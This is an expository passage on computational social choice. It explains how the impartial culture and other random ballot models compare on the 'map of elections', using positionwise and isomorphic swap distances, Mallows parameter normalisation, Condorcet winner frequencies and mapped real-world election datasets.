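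The perturbed culture lies on the path between uniformity and identity. If each voter casts the common ranking with probability θ, the expected matrix is a fraction θ of the way from uniformity to identity. With θ = 5%, it has moved only a twentieth of the maximum distance, yet majority cycles disappear in large electorates. A small positionwise distance from IC therefore does not guarantee similar results.

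The path from uniformity to antagonism keeps every pair of candidates tied in expectation. With three candidates and independent voters, moving along this path raises the share of voters who rank B, the middle candidate in both opposing rankings, in the middle, so the limiting probability of a majority cycle falls from 8.8% to 0%. On the path from identity to antagonism, a growing share of voters adopts the reverse ranking, but the original favourite remains the Condorcet winner until the two camps are equal in size.

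### Approximating the profiles in practice

Identity and antagonism are easy to generate. A program draws one ranking at random, then copies it for every voter to produce identity, or gives half of the voters the reverse to produce antagonism. *Map of Elections*, Szufa's thesis, recommends approximating uniformity with IC ballots, and stratification with separate random shuffles of the two halves of the candidates.

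The prefsampling library includes a stratification sampler whose weight parameter sets the relative size of the better class. With ten candidates and a weight of 0.3, the better class has three candidates, so a Condorcet winner exists as often as under IC with three candidates. Each permitted ranking has probability 1/(k! · (m − k)!), where m is the number of candidates and k is the size of the better class. The documentation incorrectly gives this probability as 1/k!. With four candidates and k = 2, that formula would give each of the four permitted rankings a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2, when the correct probability is 1/4 each.

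With many candidates and a large number n of voters, the average positionwise distance between an IC sample and uniformity is about 0.94/√n of the maximum. This is about 0.09 with 100 voters and 0.009 with 10,000. A random stratification sample is about half as far from its target, because random variation moves candidates only within their own half of the ranking.

One can also start from the matrix and construct ballots that fit it. Faliszewski and colleagues did this for elections with eight candidates and 96 voters, because exact uniformity would require at least 40,320 voters. They scaled the uniformity matrix so that every candidate is in every position 12 times, then sampled ballots from it.

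The 2021 paper by Boehmer and colleagues describes a general method for matrices of whole-number counts. The method finds a ranking that uses only positions with a count above zero, adds as many copies of it to the election as the counts allow, subtracts them from the matrix, and repeats until every count is zero. For m candidates, this needs at most m² − 2m + 2 different rankings, which is 10 for four candidates and 9,802 for 100.

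An election can match the uniformity matrix exactly and still differ from uniformity in other ways. With 100 candidates and 100 voters, a cyclic profile like Zwicker's has exactly the uniformity matrix, but it contains majorities of 99 to 1. An IC sample deviates slightly from the matrix, but its head-to-head contests are usually close. For experiments on Condorcet winners or cycles, the IC sample is much closer to uniformity.

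## Where random ballots lie among other models of elections

Researchers can use the positionwise distance to compare the impartial culture (IC) with many other models at once. Szufa and colleagues do this with a *map of elections*, in which each point is one election and similar elections lie close together.

### Drawing the map

A map needs a set of elections, a distance between any two of them, and a way of placing points on a plane. The first map, from 2020, held 800 elections. The main dataset that Szufa and colleagues published in 2025 has 480, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters. Sixteen models supplied 20 elections apiece:

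- IC
- the Walsh and Conitzer models of single-peaked ballots, and a circular version described below
- a single-crossing model, in which the voters can stand in a line so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers the first is at one end
- the balanced and caterpillar group-separable models
- nine models that place voters and candidates at random points in a cube or on a sphere, in various dimensions

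The urn and Mallows models supplied 80 elections each, because their parameters can produce anything from IC to near-unanimity. The researchers added the four reference profiles (identity, uniformity, antagonism and stratification) and 80 mixtures of them as landmarks. The full set has 564 points, which form 158,766 pairs.

A program computes the positionwise distance between every pair of elections, then represents each election as a point and treats the points as if springs connected them. Each spring's natural length equals the distance between its two elections, and the program moves the points until the springs are stretched or compressed as little as possible. The axes have no meaning, so only the points' relative positions matter.

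No flat drawing can reproduce all the distances. The 20 IC elections, for example, are all about equally far from one another, but at most three points on a plane can be equally far apart. The distances on the map still have a correlation of 0.98 with the positionwise distances. For pairs at least a tenth of the maximum distance apart, the two distances differ by about 16% on average, and by 7% when one of the pair is an IC election. Szufa and colleagues checked their conclusions against the positionwise distances and advise others to do the same.

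### Where the impartial culture lands

The IC elections form a small cluster next to uniformity. Most of the other models also form clusters, and only the Mallows and urn elections stretch across the map from uniformity to identity. In maps with 1,000 or 2,000 voters, the IC cluster is even smaller because the share of voters who place a given candidate at a given position gets closer to 1/m.

A paper that uses only IC therefore tests its method on one small region of the map. Drawing 100,000 IC elections instead of 100 makes the estimates more precise, but the additional elections fall in the same region. Szufa and colleagues conclude that experiments using only IC are likely to give biased results.

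IC gives every profile the same probability, so if nearly all IC samples land near uniformity on the map, nearly all possible profiles of that size do too. The other models cover most of the map with a tiny fraction of the possible profiles. An experimenter who wants to know about a typical profile, with all profiles counted equally, should use IC, but studying different kinds of electorate requires other models as well, because real profiles aren't drawn uniformly at random.

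The size of the bias depends on what the experiment measures. Finding the winners under Harmonic Borda takes steadily less time as elections get farther from uniformity, so an estimate from IC alone would be far too high for most of the map. For the Dodgson rule, however, running times under IC are typical.

The maps for 10, 20 and 100 candidates look much alike, but the map for four candidates is less informative. Four candidates allow only 24 rankings, so elections from different models share many ballots. With four candidates and 50 voters, deleting 20% to 50% of the voters from each of two elections is often enough to make them identical except for names. With ten candidates, this typically requires deleting 85% to 97%.

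### Circular ballots in the same place

Some highly structured elections lie in the same place as IC. Suppose the candidates are arranged around a circle instead of along a line. A ballot is *single-peaked on a circle* if, for every k, its top k candidates form an unbroken arc. Szufa and colleagues give the example of people in different time zones choosing a time for a video call, where the options run around the clock.

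Conitzer's method of drawing a random favourite and adding its neighbours by coin tosses also works when the candidates are arranged in a circle. With m candidates, it then gives m · 2^(m−2) equally likely ballots. For four candidates, these are 16 of the 24 possible rankings. For 100 candidates, they are about 3 × 10^31 of roughly 9 × 10^157 rankings.

Rotating the circle by one place turns every permitted ballot into another permitted ballot, so each candidate has probability 1/m of being in each position, as under IC. Both models therefore have the uniformity matrix as their expected frequency matrix, and the positionwise distance depends only on frequency matrices.

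The matrix does not show how candidates' positions depend on each other within a ballot. With 100 candidates and a voter whose favourite is A, A's neighbour on the circle is in second place with probability 1/99 under IC and 1/2 on a circle. The candidate opposite A can be in any remaining position under IC, but can be no higher than 51st on a circle, because the arc of ranked candidates must first grow halfway round.

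The two models are also similar in substance for some purposes, at least when there are few candidates. A reflection of the circle can exchange any two candidates, so every pair is tied in expectation and the formula for cycles in cultures of indifference applies. Among any three of four candidates on a circle, one is ranked between the other two on half of the ballots, and each of the others is in the middle on a quarter. The limiting probability of a cycle among the three is then exactly 1/12. Large elections with four candidates therefore have a Condorcet winner with probability 5/6, or 83.3%, compared with 82.5% under IC.

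With 100 candidates, the program for Harmonic Borda took an average of 22 seconds on the circular elections and 156 seconds on the IC elections. An experimenter who dropped one model as redundant because the two clusters overlap would have missed this difference.

Elections with voters and candidates at random points on a circle or sphere lie in the same area for a similar reason. Balanced group-separable elections would lie there too if the number of candidates were a power of two. With 100 candidates the symmetry is imperfect, and they lie slightly to one side.

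### Comparing whole ballots

The *isomorphic swap distance*, the more precise measure from the comparison of reference profiles, avoids this problem by comparing the ballots themselves. It is the total swap distance between the ballots of two elections, with candidates and voters matched to make that total as small as possible. It is zero only if the elections are identical except for the names of candidates and voters.

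The two four-voter profiles that share the uniformity matrix have a positionwise distance of 0. The first has the ballots ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and the second has ABCD, BADC, CDAB and DCBA. Both contain ABCD and CDAB. Each of the other two ballots in the first profile is three swaps away from every ballot in the second, so the total swap distance is 6 if the candidates keep their names. No renaming gives a smaller total. The largest possible swap distance for elections of this size is 12, so these profiles are half the maximum distance apart.

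The best matchings are hard to find. For one fixed renaming of the candidates, a standard algorithm quickly finds the best way to pair the voters, but m candidates have m! renamings, which is 40,320 for eight candidates and about 9 × 10^157 for 100. The thesis *Map of Elections* reports that the problem is computationally hard even when the correct pairing of the voters is known. By contrast, Szufa and colleagues computed the positionwise distances for each of their maps in at most a few hours on a desktop computer.

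On a varied set of 340 small elections, the correlation between the positionwise and isomorphic swap distances was 0.745. The positionwise distance is therefore a reasonable substitute overall, but it is unreliable for particular elections, especially near uniformity. For elections with about ten candidates or fewer, a researcher with enough computing power can use the isomorphic swap distance instead.

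### Agreement, diversity and polarization

Faliszewski and colleagues used the isomorphic swap distance to map 292 elections with eight candidates and 96 voters each. To explain positions on the map by properties of the ballots, they used three indices, two of which came up in the comparison of reference profiles. The agreement index is the average head-to-head margin as a share of the electorate, and the polarization index measures how much closer the ballots are to the best pair of rankings than to the best single ranking.

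The third is the *diversity index*. For each k, let κ_k be the smallest possible total swap distance from each ballot to the nearest of k rankings. The index is the sum κ_1 + κ_2/2 + κ_3/3 + … + κ_n/n, divided by n · m(m − 1)/2. It is high if the ballots remain far from the chosen rankings even when k is large.

In uniformity with three candidates and six voters, the totals κ_1 to κ_6 are 9, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The sum is 9 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 12.7, and dividing by 18 gives 0.71. In antagonism, only κ_1 is above zero, because two rankings match every ballot. With three candidates, the indices are these:

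| Profile | Agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniformity | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Antagonism | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Stratification needs an even number of candidates. With four, it has an agreement index of 0.67, a diversity index of 0.22 and a polarization index of 0.17, so it is closest to identity on all three indices.

The diversity index has two weaknesses. It gives antagonism 0.5 although its voters hold only two opinions, and its value for uniformity keeps growing as candidates are added, so values for elections with different numbers of candidates are not comparable. Faliszewski and colleagues would like a better normalisation. The totals κ_k are also hard to compute, so the researchers used approximate search methods.

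Across the 292 elections, agreement falls with distance from identity, diversity with distance from uniformity, and polarization with distance from antagonism. All three correlations are stronger than −0.9. The last two are empirical findings, but the first follows partly from algebra. The isomorphic swap distance from an election to identity is κ_1, and if the election has no majority cycle, the agreement index equals 1 − 2κ_1 / (n · m(m − 1)/2).

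A plot of agreement against diversity, after stretching and rotating, looks much like the map, with IC at the diverse corner. Mallows elections run from that corner to identity. Urn elections with high contagion lie between identity and antagonism because they contain few different ballots. With α = 1 and 1,000 voters, the expected number of different ballots is at most about 7.5. Elections from random points on a circle, which are next to IC under the positionwise distance, lie between diversity and polarization.

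The two single-peaked models also lie apart on the plot, with the Conitzer elections nearer antagonism and the Walsh elections nearer identity. With eight candidates, a ballot that runs straight along the line from one end to the other has probability 25% under Conitzer's method and about 1.6% under Walsh's. Conitzer's method therefore produces many pairs of opposite ballots.

### Spacing the Mallows model evenly

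The Mallows model can cover the whole path from identity to uniformity, but only if the experimenter chooses the dispersion parameter φ carefully. Many papers use equally spaced values of φ, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but these don't cover the path evenly. The table shows the average ballot's distance from the central ranking, as a percentage of the distance under IC.

| φ | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
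|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 89% |

With 100 candidates, if φ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 95% of elections are closer to identity than to uniformity. An experimenter who tested φ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 would have no elections in the two thirds of the range from identity to uniformity that are nearest IC.

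Boehmer and colleagues proposed a normalised parameter, norm-φ, in their 2021 paper on the reference profiles. The experimenter chooses a value between 0 and 1, and the program finds the φ for which the average swap distance from the central ranking is norm-φ times the IC value of m(m − 1)/4. A norm-φ of 0.5 gives an election halfway between identity and uniformity, whatever the number of candidates. For a norm-φ of 0.75, the program uses φ = 0.83 with ten candidates and φ = 0.977 with 100. The 80 Mallows elections on the map have uniformly drawn values of norm-φ and are spread evenly along the path.

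*Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) examines what happens in experiments when φ is fixed and the number of candidates varies. A trend in the results may come from the larger number of candidates or from the more similar ballots, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A finding about an algorithm at a particular φ may also fail to hold for a different number of candidates. The normalised version of the model fits three recorded datasets better than the ordinary version does. The paper still advises choosing by application, because the ordinary version could suit a ranking of products in which every newly added product is worse than the existing ones.

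### Condorcet winners across the models

Of the 480 elections on the map, 264 have a Condorcet winner, or 55%. Among the 20 IC elections, only one does.

The formula for large electorates, P(m) = m · E[Φ(Y)^(m−1)], gives a 0.088 probability of a Condorcet winner with 100 candidates, or about 1.8 elections in 20. But the formula does not account for head-to-head ties, which make Condorcet winners rarer when the number of voters is even.

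We can correct for this approximately. A candidate needs 51 of the 100 votes, half a vote more than the midpoint between 50 and 51. Once the candidate's own numbers are fixed, the standard deviation of its vote in a contest is about √(100/6), or 4.08 votes, so half a vote is 0.12 standard deviations. Replacing Φ(Y) with Φ(Y − 0.12) in the formula lowers the probability from 8.8% to about 5.1%, or one election in 20. The match with the dataset is partly luck, since a probability of 8.8% would also produce at most one Condorcet winner in 20 elections almost half the time.

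The even number of voters matters for other models too. Single-peaked, single-crossing and group-separable elections always have a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. With 100 voters, only about half of the elections from each of the Conitzer, balanced group-separable and random-points-on-a-line models had one. With 101 voters, all 120 elections from these structured models would have had one, and the overall share with a Condorcet winner would have been well above 55%.

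That overall share also depends on how many elections the researchers took from each model, so it is not an estimate of how common Condorcet winners are. On the map, almost all elections from cubes with three or more dimensions had a Condorcet winner, as did most elections up to three quarters of the way from identity to uniformity. Condorcet winners become rare only close to uniformity, where IC lies.

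### Where recorded elections fall

Szufa and colleagues also mapped 165 elections based on recorded data, with ten candidates and 100 voters each. They took 15 from each of 11 sources, which fall into three types:

- political elections, including city council elections in Glasgow and parliamentary elections in Ireland
- sports competitions, including the Tour de France and figure skating
- surveys, for example about kinds of sushi

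To prepare the data, the researchers broke ties at random and completed partial ballots by copying the next choice of another voter whose ballot began the same way. They then kept the ten candidates with the highest Borda scores and drew 100 ballots with replacement. All 15 sushi elections are samples from a single survey of 5,000 people, so the 165 elections are far from independent.

The recorded elections occupy a small part of the map. Except for some sports competitions, they are closer to uniformity than to identity, and none is near antagonism. The political elections cluster next to Mallows elections and elections from high-dimensional cubes. Urn elections are generally farther away.

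For each type, the researchers searched for the norm-φ whose Mallows elections were closest on average. Distances are shares of the maximum.

| Type of election | Best norm-φ | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.750 | 0.15 |
| Survey | 0.730 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.534 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.700 | 0.22 |

An IC election with 100 voters is about 0.09 from uniformity through random variation alone, so the fit for political elections is fairly good. At a norm-φ of 0.75 with ten candidates, a voter prefers the first candidate in the central ranking to the last with probability 77%, compared with 50% under IC. Political elections are thus only about a quarter of the way from uniformity to identity, but they have enough agreement to make a Condorcet winner very likely in a large electorate.

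One source, a survey in which people ranked cities, did resemble IC. The respondents had ranked only their six favourites, and the procedure filled in the rest of their ballots at random. Szufa and colleagues say this partly explains the resemblance, but they also found no particular structure in the ballots.

Boehmer and Schaar mapped 12 further datasets, mostly from sports, music charts and rankings by several criteria. Many of these elections are much closer to identity than the political ones. Tennis rankings, for example, change little from week to week. Across all 12 datasets, 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner.

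Only one of the 12 datasets was clearly closer to antagonism than to stratification. In it, the candidates are 216 cities and the voters are 12 measures of the quality of life. Some of these measures conflict, since big cities tend to have both good health care and polluted air. Only 37% of the elections drawn from this dataset had a Condorcet winner.

The ballots in the other datasets agree most about the best and worst candidates, which helps to explain why antagonism is rare. Boehmer and Schaar compared pairs of ballots with 15 candidates. On average, two ballots shared 6.1 of their top eight candidates, 6.1 of their bottom eight and 5.3 of their middle eight. Under IC, all three averages would be 4.3. Under antagonism the pattern is reversed, with about 4.5 at the top and bottom and 7.5 in the middle, because opposing camps rank the same candidates in the middle.

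Boehmer and colleagues recommend several models for realistic ballots, including Mallows, low-contagion urn and five-dimensional cube models. These models fall in the triangle between identity, uniformity and elections from random points in two or more dimensions, with IC at the uniformity corner. For the Mallows model, Szufa and colleagues suggest a norm-φ between 0.7 and 0.8 to stay close to typical recorded elections, or between 0.5 and 0.8 to cover their full range.
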